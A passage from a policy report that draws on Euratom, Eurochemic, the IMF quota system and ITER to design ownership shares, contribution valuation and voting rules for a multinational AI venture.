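Under the treaty, ownership came through joint undertakings, which were companies of outstanding importance to the nuclear industry, rather than through the payments or votes. The treaty left the division of capital among states to each company's statutes, which the Council had to approve. Euratom, outside states and their citizens could also invest, but only if the Council agreed unanimously.

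The Council could also grant privileges to a joint undertaking, again by unanimous vote. According to the French text of the annex published by CVCE, these included exemption from direct taxes and from customs duties on scientific equipment, and freedom of entry for staff from member states. A joint undertaking could also obtain a licence for a patent it needed for its research even if the owner objected, but it had to pay compensation.

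Euratom could ask for information in return for tax exemptions. According to the European Commission (2011), a German company, HKG, received tax exemptions for a nuclear power station and was to give Euratom the non-patentable knowledge it gained from the project. This gave the other members the right to use that knowledge without holding a share. A joint AI project could similarly offer a private developer tax relief in exchange for safety data.

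One joint undertaking, SENA, was a French company set up to build and run a power station at Chooz, near the Belgian border. Its statutes, which appear in the Euratom Council's *Decision on the establishment of the 'Société d'énergie nucléaire franco-belge des Ardennes'* (1961), divided the capital into 10,000 shares. The French state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), held 5,000, and only companies or citizens of other Euratom countries could hold the remaining 5,000. Whenever one side put in new capital, the other had to match it, so neither could dilute the other's stake.

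The two sides had equal numbers of directors, but the chairman was always one of EDF's and had a casting vote. EDF could therefore win an ordinary vote alone. Borrowing, property deals and orders above 400,000 francs needed two-thirds of the votes, so on a full board of twelve, EDF's six directors had to persuade at least two of the six foreign directors. The threshold for orders was low enough to cover most large contracts for a power station.

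The foreign owners were also entitled to half the electricity, in proportion to their holding. This was probably worth more to them than the dividend. Shareholders were to receive 5 per cent a year on their paid-up capital if profits allowed, but they could not claim a missed payment from later profits. A claim on output keeps its value even in a year without profits. The members of an AI project could similarly own shares of a data centre and each receive computing time in proportion to their share.

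### Eurochemic

Twelve western European countries agreed in December 1957 to found Eurochemic, a company that would recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. It had more member countries than Euratom and was much closer to an ordinary company. The statutes, printed in the Austrian Parliament's *Übereinkommen über die Gründung der Europäischen Gesellschaft für die chemische Aufarbeitung bestrahlter* (1959), created 400 shares worth $20 million in total. The German government and the French atomic energy commission took 68 each, Belgium and Italy 44 each, Sweden 32, and the Netherlands and Switzerland 30 each. The other five countries took between 6 and 22 each. Spain joined later.

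Each share carried one vote. Decisions on new capital, the borrowing limit, changes to the statutes and dissolution needed the votes of two-thirds of all shares, or 267, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against. France and Germany together held 136 shares, enough to block such a decision, and no other pair could do so. Any change in how the capital was divided also needed the approval of three-quarters of the participating governments, each with one vote. This rule is similar to a protection for small founders that appears in Forethought's main text but not in its draft treaty.

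The plant was built at Mol in Belgium. The Belgian government estimated its cost at 1 billion Belgian francs in the Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention relative à la Constitution* (1958). At the exchange rate of the time, this equalled the $20 million the shareholders had subscribed, which was enough to build the plant if nothing went wrong but left nothing for early losses.

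The plant opened in 1966 and had reprocessed 181.5 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium by 1974, little more than 20 tonnes a year, according to the history website Eurochemic. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996) attributes the company's failure to become the core of a European industry to the plant's small size and competition from national projects. Some of that competition came from shareholders: France opened a far larger plant at La Hague in 1966, and Germany opened a pilot plant at Karlsruhe in 1971. Owning 17 per cent of the company gave neither country enough reason not to build its own plant, especially as Eurochemic had helped to spread the technology among its members.

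Reprocessing stopped in 1974, but the costs continued. According to Eurochemic, more than 190 employees maintained the site for ten years before anyone decided to dismantle the plant. The Netherlands left the company in 1975 and Turkey in 1980, according to the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive. Belgium could not leave, because the convention barred a country from withdrawing while the company's headquarters or one of its plants remained there. Belgium had started with 11 per cent of the shares and gradually took over the installations.

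A failed AI project might leave model weights too dangerous to publish, much as a nuclear project can leave radioactive waste. Somebody would have to guard or destroy the weights after the members had lost interest. The founders could decide in advance who will do this and set aside the money, because a state that expects no more dividends has little reason to pay later.

### The Supply Agency's power over uranium

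Euratom's Supply Agency also had shareholders, but their shares gave them almost nothing. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision establishing Statutes for the Euratom Supply Agency* (2008) set the agency's capital at €5.824 million. Germany, France, Italy and Britain, then still a member, each subscribed €672,000, or 11.5 per cent. Belgium and the Netherlands subscribed €192,000 each, the smallest subscribers €32,000 each, and Luxembourg and Malta nothing. A new member had to pay only a tenth of its subscription on joining, unless the Council called for more.

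The five founders on this list subscribed €2.4 million, in shares of 28, 28, 28, 8 and 8 percent. These shares almost exactly match the treaty's 1957 scale for the operating budget, so the original division had apparently lasted half a century. By 2008 it had little to do with how much uranium members used. Italy, which had closed its last nuclear power station in 1990, subscribed as much as France and more than three times as much as Sweden, which had ten reactors.

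The mismatch did little harm because little depended on how much each member paid. Subscriptions earned no dividend or interest, and members could get back only what they had paid in, and only if the Agency closed. Subscriptions helped determine how many seats each member had on a committee. Germany paid 21 times as much as Lithuania and had four seats to Lithuania's two. But the committee only gave advice. The Commission appointed the Agency's head and could give the Agency instructions and veto its decisions.

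The Agency's importance came from its legal powers under the 1957 treaty. Anyone who produced uranium ore or nuclear fuel in a member state had to offer it to the Agency before using, selling or storing it. With some exceptions, only the Agency could sign supply contracts, including contracts for imports. Users told it what they needed, and it matched their orders with the supplies on offer. If there was not enough for everyone, it had to divide each offer in proportion to the orders. It could not favour a user because of its nationality or subscription.

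In practice the Agency used this power lightly. Uranium was plentiful, and from 1960 a simplified procedure let users negotiate directly with suppliers and bring the contract to the Agency for signature. France argued that the supply rules had lapsed and bought material without going through the Agency. The European Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971, but the dispute showed how much the monopoly depended on members' cooperation.

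Advanced AI chips are a better target for such a power, because few companies can make them and buyers compete for them. A treaty could give a joint project the first option on every advanced chip made in its members' territory or imported into it. For a small member, a guaranteed allocation of chips might be worth more than a few per cent of the equity, since the chips would be useful even if the project never paid a dividend. The option would bind only the members' own companies, so a group without chip factories could not force a foreign manufacturer to sell, just as Euratom could not force foreign mines to. A group that included the Netherlands would have more leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

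Dividing chips in proportion to orders would encourage members to order more than they need. Suppose members order 1.5 million chips and only 1 million are available. A member that needs 100,000 and orders 100,000 gets about 67,000. If it orders 200,000 instead, it gets 125,000, and the other members get less. Euratom's treaty allowed the Agency to demand payment in advance, which would make inflated orders expensive, though rich members could afford them more easily.

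Under the treaty, a member also lost its right of equal access to the other members' ores if the Council found that it was persistently neglecting promising ore deposits, until it corrected this. An AI project could similarly suspend chip deliveries to a member that trained a frontier model without permission. Losing chips would hurt that member sooner than losing a dividend, unless it had already stockpiled enough.

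## The IMF: shares set by formula and the fight over changing them

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has 191 members and a formula for what each one's share should be. Unlike Intelsat's yearly calculation, which changed members' shares directly, the IMF's formula is not binding, and members negotiate over how far to move the actual shares towards the calculated ones.

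### What a quota determines

Each member's share is called its quota. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own reserve asset, worth roughly $1.40 each. The quota sets how much a member must pay in, normally a quarter in SDRs or major currencies and the rest in the member's own currency. It also guides how much the member can borrow. Ordinary loans are normally limited to 200 per cent of quota in a year and 600 per cent in total, but the IMF can exceed this, and in 2018 it approved more than 1,200 per cent for Argentina. The IMF also distributes new SDRs by quota. Low-income countries received about $21 billion of the $650 billion in SDRs it created in 2021.

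Each member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member (Merling 2023). Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal 2026). Its quota accounts for 3,007 of these votes. The other 1,452 are basic votes, which raise its share from 0.06 per cent of quotas to 0.09 per cent of votes. The United States has a quota of SDR 82.99 billion, according to Intelpoint's *The U.S. holds the largest IMF quota at 82.99 billion SDRs*. That is 17.4 per cent of all quotas, but 16.5 per cent of votes once basic votes are included.

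The founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11 per cent of the planned total. Quotas then grew many times over while the 250 stayed the same, and by the 2000s basic votes had shrunk to about 2 per cent. A reform agreed in 2008 roughly tripled them and fixed them at 5.5 per cent of all votes. An AI venture that wants to protect small members with equal votes should define those votes as a percentage of the total, because its capital could grow much faster than the IMF's.

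### The formula, term by term

Members agreed on the present formula in 2008:

calculated share ∝ (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each word stands for the member's percentage of the total for all members.

- GDP is a three-year average, with a weight of 60 per cent on market exchange rates and 40 per cent on purchasing power parity.
- Openness is the five-year average of all current payments and receipts, including trade, investment income and transfers.
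- Variability measures how far current receipts and net capital flows have strayed from their trend over 13 years.
- Reserves are the government's holdings of foreign currency, gold and SDRs, averaged over a year.

GDP and reserves indicate how much a country can contribute, while openness and variability are meant to indicate how likely it is to need a loan. The exponent of 0.95 narrows the gaps between countries, so if one country's weighted sum is 100 times another's, its calculated share is only 79 times as large. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100.

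The IMF (2025) has updated the formula's data through 2023. The example below instead uses the 2025 GDP figures from the six-member venture, converted to shares of the world total, and rough estimates for the other three terms.

| % of total | China | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, market rates | 16.5 | 0.25 |
| GDP, PPP | 19.7 | 1.1 |
| GDP blend | 17.8 | 0.59 |
| Openness (estimated) | 10 | 0.25 |
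| Variability (estimated) | 9 | 0.4 |
| Reserves (estimated) | 25 | 0.3 |
| Weighted sum | 14.5 | 0.45 |

The two sums, written as fractions and raised to the power 0.95, become 0.160 for China and 0.0058 for Nigeria. The results for all members add up to roughly 1.19, and dividing by that total gives calculated shares of 13.4 per cent for China and 0.49 per cent for Nigeria. Compression lowers China's share by about one percentage point and slightly raises Nigeria's.

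### Calculated and actual shares

Nigeria's actual quota share is 0.52 per cent, close to what the formula gives it. The gap is much larger for several large members. The actual shares below, except the American one, come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The calculated shares are estimates made in the same way as China's.

| % of quotas | Calculated (estimated) | Actual | Difference |
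|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.5 | 17.4 | +1.9 |
| China | 13.4 | 6.4 | −7.0 |
| Japan | 3.9 | 6.5 | +2.6 |
| France | 3.0 | 4.2 | +1.2 |

These estimates are crude, but every gap would remain even if the three estimated terms were all a fifth too high for China, or a fifth too low for the other countries. China's quota share is less than half of its calculated share and slightly smaller than Japan's quota share.

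### Why the gap persists

Shares always add up to 100 per cent, so other members have to lose whatever China gains. If China rose to 13.4 per cent and everyone else shrank in proportion, the American share would fall to 16.1 per cent. Nigeria, which is hardly over-represented, would drop from 0.52 to 0.48 per cent. Many members would lose share, and most of them have a vote on the change.

Any change in quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes. The United States, with 16.5 per cent, is the only member that can block a change alone, which Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) describes as an effective veto. Members raised the threshold from its original 80 per cent to 85, which preserved the American veto as the US share of the votes fell below 20 per cent. Other members can block changes by acting together. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa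 have about 14.1 per cent of the votes, slightly too few to block a change, but with the five countries that have since joined their BRICS group they have nearly 17 per cent.

Applying the formula in full could end that privilege. Because of the basic votes, a member needs about 15.8 per cent of quotas to have 15 per cent of the votes, and the formula would give the United States an estimated 15.5 per cent of quotas. The estimate is too rough to show whether the United States would fall below the threshold, but the risk gives an American government an obvious reason not to let a formula set its share.

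The IMF also can't reduce a member's quota without its consent. Members therefore realign shares by issuing new quotas and giving more of them to under-represented countries. If total quotas grow by a proportion g, and members distribute a fraction a of the increase by calculated shares and the rest in proportion to existing quotas, then

new share = old share + a × g/(1 + g) × (calculated share − old share)

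If total quotas grow by half and the whole increase is distributed by the formula, each member's share moves one-third of the way to its formula share, and China's rises from 6.4 to 8.7 per cent. If the whole increase is distributed in proportion to existing quotas, no share changes.

Pressure for new quotas is weaker because the IMF can also borrow from its members. Merling put its lending capacity in 2023 at about $1 trillion, of which quotas supplied $452 billion. Much of the rest came from credit lines called the New Arrangements to Borrow. Japan provides 18.4 per cent of these and China 8.7 per cent, and neither receives votes for them. An AI venture that can borrow or live on its revenue could likewise expand without offering votes to anyone.

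### From the 2010 agreement to the end of 2026

Finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 23 October 2010 and agreed to double quotas and shift voting shares towards emerging economies, according to the IMF's *G20 Agreement on Quotas and Governance*. The IMF's governors approved the package that December. Key parts could take effect only after three-fifths of the members (113), holding 85 per cent of the votes, had accepted them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014). The American administration had supported the deal, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The package entered into force on 26 January 2016.

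By then, China's GDP had grown from about $6 trillion to $11 trillion, so the new shares were already out of date when they took effect. China and other emerging economies had also helped found two lenders of their own, the New Development Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

The fifteenth review of quotas ended in early 2020 without an increase, although staff had tried to make losses of share easier to accept. The IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* (2018) discussed tying part of an increase to GDP and setting "dilution limits" that would cap how much share any member could lose.

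In the sixteenth review, members avoided changing the shares. On 15 December 2023 the governors approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota, which leaves each share as it was. Many members would also have supported a realignment, Context.ph reports. The increase takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of quotas have consented. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had done so. The United States had not, and the increase cannot take effect without it because all the other members together have only 82.6 per cent.

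This condition protects members that are slow to ratify. If each increase had taken effect as soon as its member consented and paid, those 132 consents would have cut the American quota share from 17.4 to 12.8 per cent, and the United States would have lost its veto. Under the actual rule, the other members had to wait for their increases too.

In May 2026 the board moved the deadline for consent to the quota increase to 15 November, and it can extend it again, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The American administration had asked Congress for the increase in its April budget request. The Treasury says the increase has no budget cost because the United States would lend less through its credit line in exchange, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *The President’s FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions*.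 In June a House committee published an amendment to the annual defence bill that would authorise the increase. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking approval from Congress in mid-October, as *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports. By then the reform had waited almost three years for Congress, although it takes nothing from the United States and the administration supports it.

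The delay also holds up the next attempt at realignment. The seventeenth review cannot conclude until Congress approves the money for the sixteenth, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026). In 2023 the governors asked for possible approaches to realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025. By April 2026 they had a list of eight principles without any numbers, published by the IMF (2026). The principles call for shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the poorest members, without "excessive change" in any one review.

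Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect the 2028 review to be the first chance since 2010 to shift votes significantly, and note that the United States and Japan are reluctant to increase China's role much. Bessent wants any realignment to follow a new formula, which members would have to negotiate first. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would have the United States oppose a quota increase for any of the ten largest shareholders that failed tests of its currency policy, unless the president waived the rule (Congress.wiki, *Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026*, 2026).

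### Whether the formula drives the shares

The first formula was designed to produce a result chosen in advance. Raymond Mikesell, then an economist at the US Treasury, recalled in *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994) that his superior, Harry Dexter White, asked him for a formula in April 1943. White let him choose the weights but set the targets. The United States was to have about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less than the Soviet Union. These were the main wartime allies, ranked by their importance to Washington. Mikesell tried combinations of national income, gold and dollar holdings, and trade until the results roughly matched White's targets. At the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, he explained the factors to the other delegations without disclosing the formula, and they still bargained over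 the results.

Later bargains also affected quota shares. France and Britain agreed in 1990 to share a rank, and they have exactly the same quota share, 4.23 per cent, which no statistical formula would give two economies. Negotiators can also see who gains before they choose a formula, because IMF staff have published each member's calculated share under many variants, including some that drop variability or change the compression. Dropping variability and moving its weight to GDP would raise China's weighted sum in the example from 14.5 to 15.8 per cent and lower France's from 3.0 to 2.8.

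In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), Phillip Lipscy compared the IMF with the World Bank, which has nearly the same members and similar rules. He found that voting shares at the World Bank responded more readily to changes in members' economic weight. He attributes this to development lending having more competitors, so dissatisfied states can more credibly threaten to go elsewhere. That suggests bargaining power matters more than the choice of formula. However, the World Bank's latest shareholding review also ended without a realignment, because too few members supported issuing new shares.

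Still, the formula has some influence. Members used it to distribute much of the increase agreed in 2010, and a government that asks for a larger share has a stronger case if the formula supports it. The formula probably affects the direction of changes in shares more than their speed. In an AI venture, where a member's weight might double between two meetings, the main difficulty would be changing shares quickly enough.

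### Rules for a venture whose members change quickly

The IMF must review quotas at least every five years, but a review can end with no change, and then the old shares continue. An AI venture could reverse that default by recalculating shares from published data on fixed dates and letting the new shares take effect unless members voted to stop them. States would find this easiest to accept at the start, when few know whether they will gain or lose from later resets.

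Members should reset shares when the venture calls for capital. In the equation above, a venture whose capital quadruples has a g of 3, so distributing all the new shares by formula closes three-quarters of every gap without cancelling anyone's existing shares. The faster a venture grows, the less it needs to take from its founders to keep shares current. It could still limit sudden swings, for instance by capping changes in each share at three percentage points a year. A member whose calculated share jumped from 5 to 20 per cent would then need five years to catch up, which may be too slow for AI.

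The IMF's two long delays arose in a national legislature after the government had agreed. Founding laws should therefore authorise resets of shares in advance, along with payments up to a stated ceiling. A member that declined to pay above the ceiling would lose share, as in Intelsat's interim period, but could not delay the others.

If founders insist on special rights, such as a veto, the treaty should set a firm expiry date for them, which Intelsat's interim agreement lacked, and specify the rule that replaces them. Without a specified replacement, the members that gain from the lapse could wait for it, and the rest might prefer to extend the old terms rather than risk having none. The IMF has a weak version of this provision. Its 2008 agreement included purchasing power parity and compression in the formula for 20 years, after which members are to review them, but nothing changes automatically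 in 2028.

The threshold for revising the rules should be low enough that no member can block a revision alone. If the largest member has L per cent of the votes, the threshold can be at most 100 − L per cent. In the six-member venture with separate keys, the United States has one-third of the votes, so a two-thirds threshold just meets this test and 60 per cent leaves some margin. In Forethought's plan, the United States has 52 per cent, so no supermajority meets the test, and the drafters would have to cap the votes one member can cast on revisions. Since resets change L, the drafters should define the threshold in relation to the largest member's current votes.

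A share granted as compensation needs its own rule. If the formula counts current computing power, a state that keeps its promise to stop building will lose share at every reset, and one that secretly continues will gain. Varra's share would have to stay fixed or depend on something that doesn't fall when a state stops building, such as population.

### The founders who pay first

Automatic resets may deter states that have to pay before anyone knows whether the venture will work. Suppose a founder pays $50 billion for half the profit rights and thinks the venture has a one in four chance of succeeding. To break even on average, the venture must be worth $400 billion if it succeeds. If the founder expects a reset to cut its stake to 30 per cent without compensation, that figure rises to $667 billion. The founder will demand a larger initial stake, pay less, or build alone, which is a realistic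 option for the United States.

The venture could answer the financial part of this objection by resetting only votes, or by making members whose profit shares grow buy the increase at market value. The loss of control is harder to compensate for, because a founder also wants votes to keep a rival from gaining a say over a dangerous technology. The United States has accepted dilution in the IMF, from about 31 per cent of the quotas planned in 1944 to 17.4 per cent today, but this took decades and it kept its veto throughout.

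Founders might accept resets that begin only after several years. But the other members might then gain votes only after the most important decisions had been made, as happened in Intelsat. A delay of two or three years, followed by resets tied to capital calls, seems a reasonable compromise, though a founder that expects to reach AGI within that time would be conceding very little.

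## ITER: paying in equipment and receiving the intellectual property

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are Europe (through Euratom), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly parts, whereas IMF members pay their quotas in money, so ITER's members had to agree how much a magnet from Japan was worth compared with a building in France.

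### Shares in a unit of account

Europe pays 5/11 of the construction cost, about 45.5 per cent, and each of the other six members pays 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. The negotiators' papers in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) give the total as 3,577.7 kIUA. One kIUA, or thousand ITER units of account, equals $1 million at January 1989 prices. Europe therefore owes about 1,626 kIUA and the others 325 each. Once the reactor is running, Europe will pay 34 per cent of the costs, Japan and the United States 13 per cent each, and the other four 10 per cent each.

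The ITER Organization, which runs the project, says it uses its own unit of account because the same part can cost very different amounts in different countries, and because wages, material prices and exchange rates change during a long construction period. The negotiators split the components into about 90 packages, gave each a fixed value and assigned them to members. The United States, for example, makes the central solenoid, the stack of magnets in the middle of the machine. That package is worth 39.6 kIUA, about 12 per cent of the American share. The United States gets the same credit whatever the package costs to make, so it pays for any overrun and normally keeps any saving.

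Under the draft rules of 2006, a member earns this credit as work on its part passes agreed milestones. Its national agency first signs an agreement with the ITER Organization that sets the part's specification, value and milestones, and then hires manufacturers. The ITER Organization normally becomes the owner when it accepts the finished part. With the council's approval, members can swap parts or supply extra ones and pay less cash. A member that gives up a part must pay whatever it costs the project to buy it elsewhere.

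The six smaller contributors supply nine-tenths of their shares in kind and the rest in cash. The project converts cash to 1989 prices, so if prices have doubled since then, a €20 million payment counts as €10 million.

This system largely avoids the quarrel over fair return that damaged Euratom's research programme, because each government mostly pays its own companies. But members still compete for the best work. Japan had wanted the reactor at Rokkasho, and Europe won the site partly by giving Japan Europe-funded contracts worth about a tenth of the construction cost. Japan therefore pays the same share as India but makes about twice as much of the equipment. Members competing to host an AI venture's main data centre could make a similar trade.

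During construction, Europe has three votes on the council and the other six members have one each. A decision needs six of the nine votes, so the others can outvote Europe only if they all agree. The total budget, the cost shares and the admission of new members require unanimity, so any member can block more spending.

### The knowledge that one-eleventh buys

ITER will generate no electricity and pay no dividends, so a member's main return, apart from work for its industry, is knowledge. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) distinguishes knowledge the project generates from background knowledge, which a member or company already had or developed outside the project.

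| Knowledge from a member or its contractors | Publicly funded fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the project | Free, irrevocable licence | Licence on terms at least as good as any other customer's | Voluntary |
| Background, in a delivered part | Free, irrevocable licence if the reactor needs it | Owner must try to license it or supply the part on reasonable terms | Voluntary |
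| Background trade secrets, in a delivered part | Owner must try to sell a licence or the part | Owner must try to license it or supply the part on reasonable terms | Voluntary |

Suppose a European company invents a cooling method while making a part for ITER. The company can own the invention, but a Korean public laboratory can use it in fusion research for free. A Korean company that wants to build fusion power stations can insist on a licence but has to pay for it. A Korean maker of jet engines has no right to the invention.

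Every member has the same rights to use ITER's intellectual property. India pays one-eleventh of the construction cost and Europe pays five-elevenths, but both can use the same knowledge. A member that leaves the project keeps its licences.

Trade secrets are the main exception. The ITER Organization gets a free licence to use them in building, running and repairing the reactor, but must keep them confidential. The treaty also covers only documented know-how. A welder's skill stays with the welder's employer, which is one reason members want to make difficult parts themselves. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), Russia's greatest benefit from ITER has been a domestic industry in superconducting materials.

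### What payment in kind cost

Six members make the superconducting cable for the reactor's largest set of magnets. The original allocation gave Japan 25 per cent of this work, Europe, Russia and South Korea 20 per cent each, the United States 8 and China 7. Each needed its own suppliers and quality tests. This arrangement gave the project some protection if one supplier failed, but it almost certainly cost more than buying the cable from two or three factories.

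Parts from different factories also have to fit together. The reactor's vacuum vessel has nine steel sectors, each weighing 440 tonnes. Europe was originally to make seven and South Korea two, but in 2016 South Korea took over two of Europe's, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). In November 2022 the ITER Organization announced that the edges of some sectors were the wrong shape for welding and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. Workers had to lift out a sector they had already installed. A single contractor could have made the same mistakes, but at ITER the repairs to one member's parts also delayed work that other members were paying for.

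Design changes caused a different problem, because the member that paid for a change was not always the one that benefited. If a change to a Japanese part would cost Japan $30 million and save Europe $100 million during assembly, the project should make it, but Japan has no reason to pay. Under the draft rules, Japan could ask the council for a remedy if it proved that the extra cost passed a threshold and that it had no other way to absorb it. An official management assessment in 2013 recommended that the members align the interests of the national agencies and the central organisation. In 2015 the members gave a new director-general more authority and a reserve fund for design changes.

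Fixed values also hid rising costs. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that the estimated cost of the American contribution had grown from $1.1 billion to about $4 billion since 2006. The American share remained 9.1 per cent. Europe once estimated its contribution at €6.6 billion. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the EU's auditors put it at €25.8 billion in October 2025, €4.2 billion more than an earlier figure. The €6.6 billion and €25.8 billion estimates may use different prices or cover different years, so they don't show that the real cost quadrupled.

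ITER was due to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2018. In 2016 the council moved the date to 2025, and the plan announced in 2024 schedules the first research operation with fusion fuel for 2035. Payment in kind cannot explain all of this delay. The reactor is also the first of its size, French nuclear regulators have to approve it, and the pandemic interrupted the work. Assembly has recently gone better, with the sixth of nine core modules installed almost six months early. Workers installed the seventh in November 2026 and expect to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026).

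### Russia's membership after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU excluded it from several research programmes, but Russia kept its share in ITER. Members can leave ITER but cannot expel one another (Andersen 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*). Every member, including Russia, would have to ratify an expulsion clause.

Russia has also continued to deliver parts, including one of the reactor's six ring-shaped magnets, which it shipped in November 2022. In June 2026 the ITER Organization signed a cooperation agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute, and the institute's head expects Russians to hold several management posts. Members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to reduce its dependence on Russia in the project.

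Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, said in December 2026 that the project could not continue without Russia, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). Russia supplies 25 systems, some of which no other country makes. Russia's bargaining power has probably declined a little, because all the large parts for the reactor's core have reached the site. A member that pays in cash is easier to replace. An AI venture that wants to be able to suspend members should therefore avoid relying on any single member for something it cannot buy elsewhere.

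### Valuing contributions to an AI venture

An AI venture could borrow ITER's method by listing what it needs, putting a value on each item and giving members credit on delivery. Making the list first would prevent states from claiming shares for whatever they had spare. But ITER's fixed values would suit AI badly, because a chip can lose much of its value in a year or two, while a fusion magnet is about as useful in 2035 as in 2025.

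The venture could credit chips at their market price on the day it can start using them. Electricity is useful only where there is a data centre. A grid connection that is ready two years early may be worth more than the power itself, so the venture could credit the amount it saves compared with using the next best site.

**Data** is harder to price. Abecassis and colleagues note that most training data is public and that expert labelling is the expensive part. The venture could credit labelled data at what it would cost to commission. Nobody can commission hospital records, so the venture could value them by training small models with and without them and measuring the improvement. A donor keeps its own copy of any data it gives, so it may give up very little.

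To value contributed staff, ITER's draft rules start from what the organisation pays its own employees in similar jobs. If a ministry pays a researcher $150,000 and the venture would pay $1 million for the same work, this rule gives the ministry $1 million in credit. That fairly measures what the venture gains, but it credits the ministry with $850,000 that the researcher gives up in pay.

**Chip-making equipment** also has a price, but a venture without a chip factory cannot use it. The venture needs the supplier's government to promise to keep allowing sales to the factories that make its chips. A board seat or a veto, like the one-issue veto Solmar received in the four-state venture, may reward that promise better than a percentage of the profits.

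Computing time shows how much the valuation method matters. Suppose one member gives 1 billion chip-hours over a year and the others contribute $8 billion in cash. Supplying those hours takes about 114,000 chips running continuously, slightly more than the minimum of 100,000 planned for each of the EU's AI gigafactories. For illustration, assume that an hour costs the donor $1.50 and that the market price falls steadily from $2.00 at signing to $1.20 by the end of the year.

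| Valuation | Price per hour | Credit | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's cost | $1.50 | $1.5 billion | 15.8% |
| Market price at signing | $2.00 | $2.0 billion | 20.0% |
| Market price as each hour is delivered | $1.60 on average | $1.6 billion | 16.7% |
| Market price after a year | $1.20 | $1.2 billion | 13.0% |

The donor's share for the same contribution ranges from 13 to 20 per cent. If the venture later distributes $100 billion, the difference is worth about $7 billion, several times what the computing cost.

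Crediting computing hours at the price at signing gives the donor a reason to deliver late. It could wait a year, rent the hours for $1.2 billion and receive $2 billion in credit. Crediting the donor's costs rewards expensive data centres and requires an audit of each one. The market price on delivery is closest to what the venture saves, but the donor would receive less credit if prices fell. A credit that drops by 4 per cent a month, or about 39 per cent over a year, would let the donor know its share in advance and remove most of the reason to wait. If market prices rose, the donor would do better to sell the hours and pay cash.

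Contributed computing hours also have to be comparable. An hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one, and hours spread over ten sites are of limited use for a single large training run. The states behind the European Future AI Initiative have pledged computing in GPU hours, so they don't have to price it until someone needs to compare it with cash.

An AI venture should probably ask its members for much more cash than ITER does, because its largest expense is chips, which are standard products that a central buyer can order. If each member insisted on contributing a data centre on its own territory, the venture would repeat ITER's divided production. Its plans will also change much faster than a reactor's, so it needs a large central budget for changes from the start.

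### Knowledge that is dangerous or easy to copy

ITER can share so much partly because fusion knowledge, like Intelsat's satellite inventions, is of little use without expensive equipment. If an AI venture gave every member an irrevocable licence and a copy of the weights, a state could join, take the copy, leave, and run the model on rented computers.

The ITER treaty restricts members to peaceful uses of what they receive, but it has little means of enforcing this. It also does not require any member to transfer technology in breach of its own export controls. In an AI venture, that exception could undo the agreement to share technology. The host state could add model weights to its control list after its partners had paid, and the partners would lose access to the weights they had joined to get.

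ITER's treatment of trade secrets may be a better model for the weights than its free licences. The central organisation would hold the weights and run the model for all members, who would not receive the weights themselves. Members could still freely share safety tests and methods for detecting misuse, except where the results would help an attacker. But a member without the weights depends on whoever controls the data centre, so the treaty would have to guarantee each member an amount of computing time and name the few grounds on which the venture could cut off a member's access. Data centres in several member states would make that guarantee more credible, though each extra site that holds the weights would increase the risk of theft.

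## Votes, vetoes and supermajorities over training and deployment

Members that depend on a central organisation to run the model need to know who can win its votes, and members' percentage shares of the vote can mislead them. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union used the same voting weights as Euratom, with 12 of 17 votes needed to pass a proposal. The other members had 2 or 4 votes each, so their combined votes for a proposal were always an even number, and Luxembourg's single vote could never raise the total from 11 to 12. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) use this case in *A Priori Voting Power* to show that a member can have a vote without having any power over the result.

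### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index measures each member's share of voting power. A member is decisive in a group that can pass a proposal if the proposal would fail without that member's votes. The member's index is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members. In the venture, Norland, Estia and Solmar have 45, 35 and 20 votes, but any two of them form a simple majority. Each is therefore decisive in two groups and has a third of the power.

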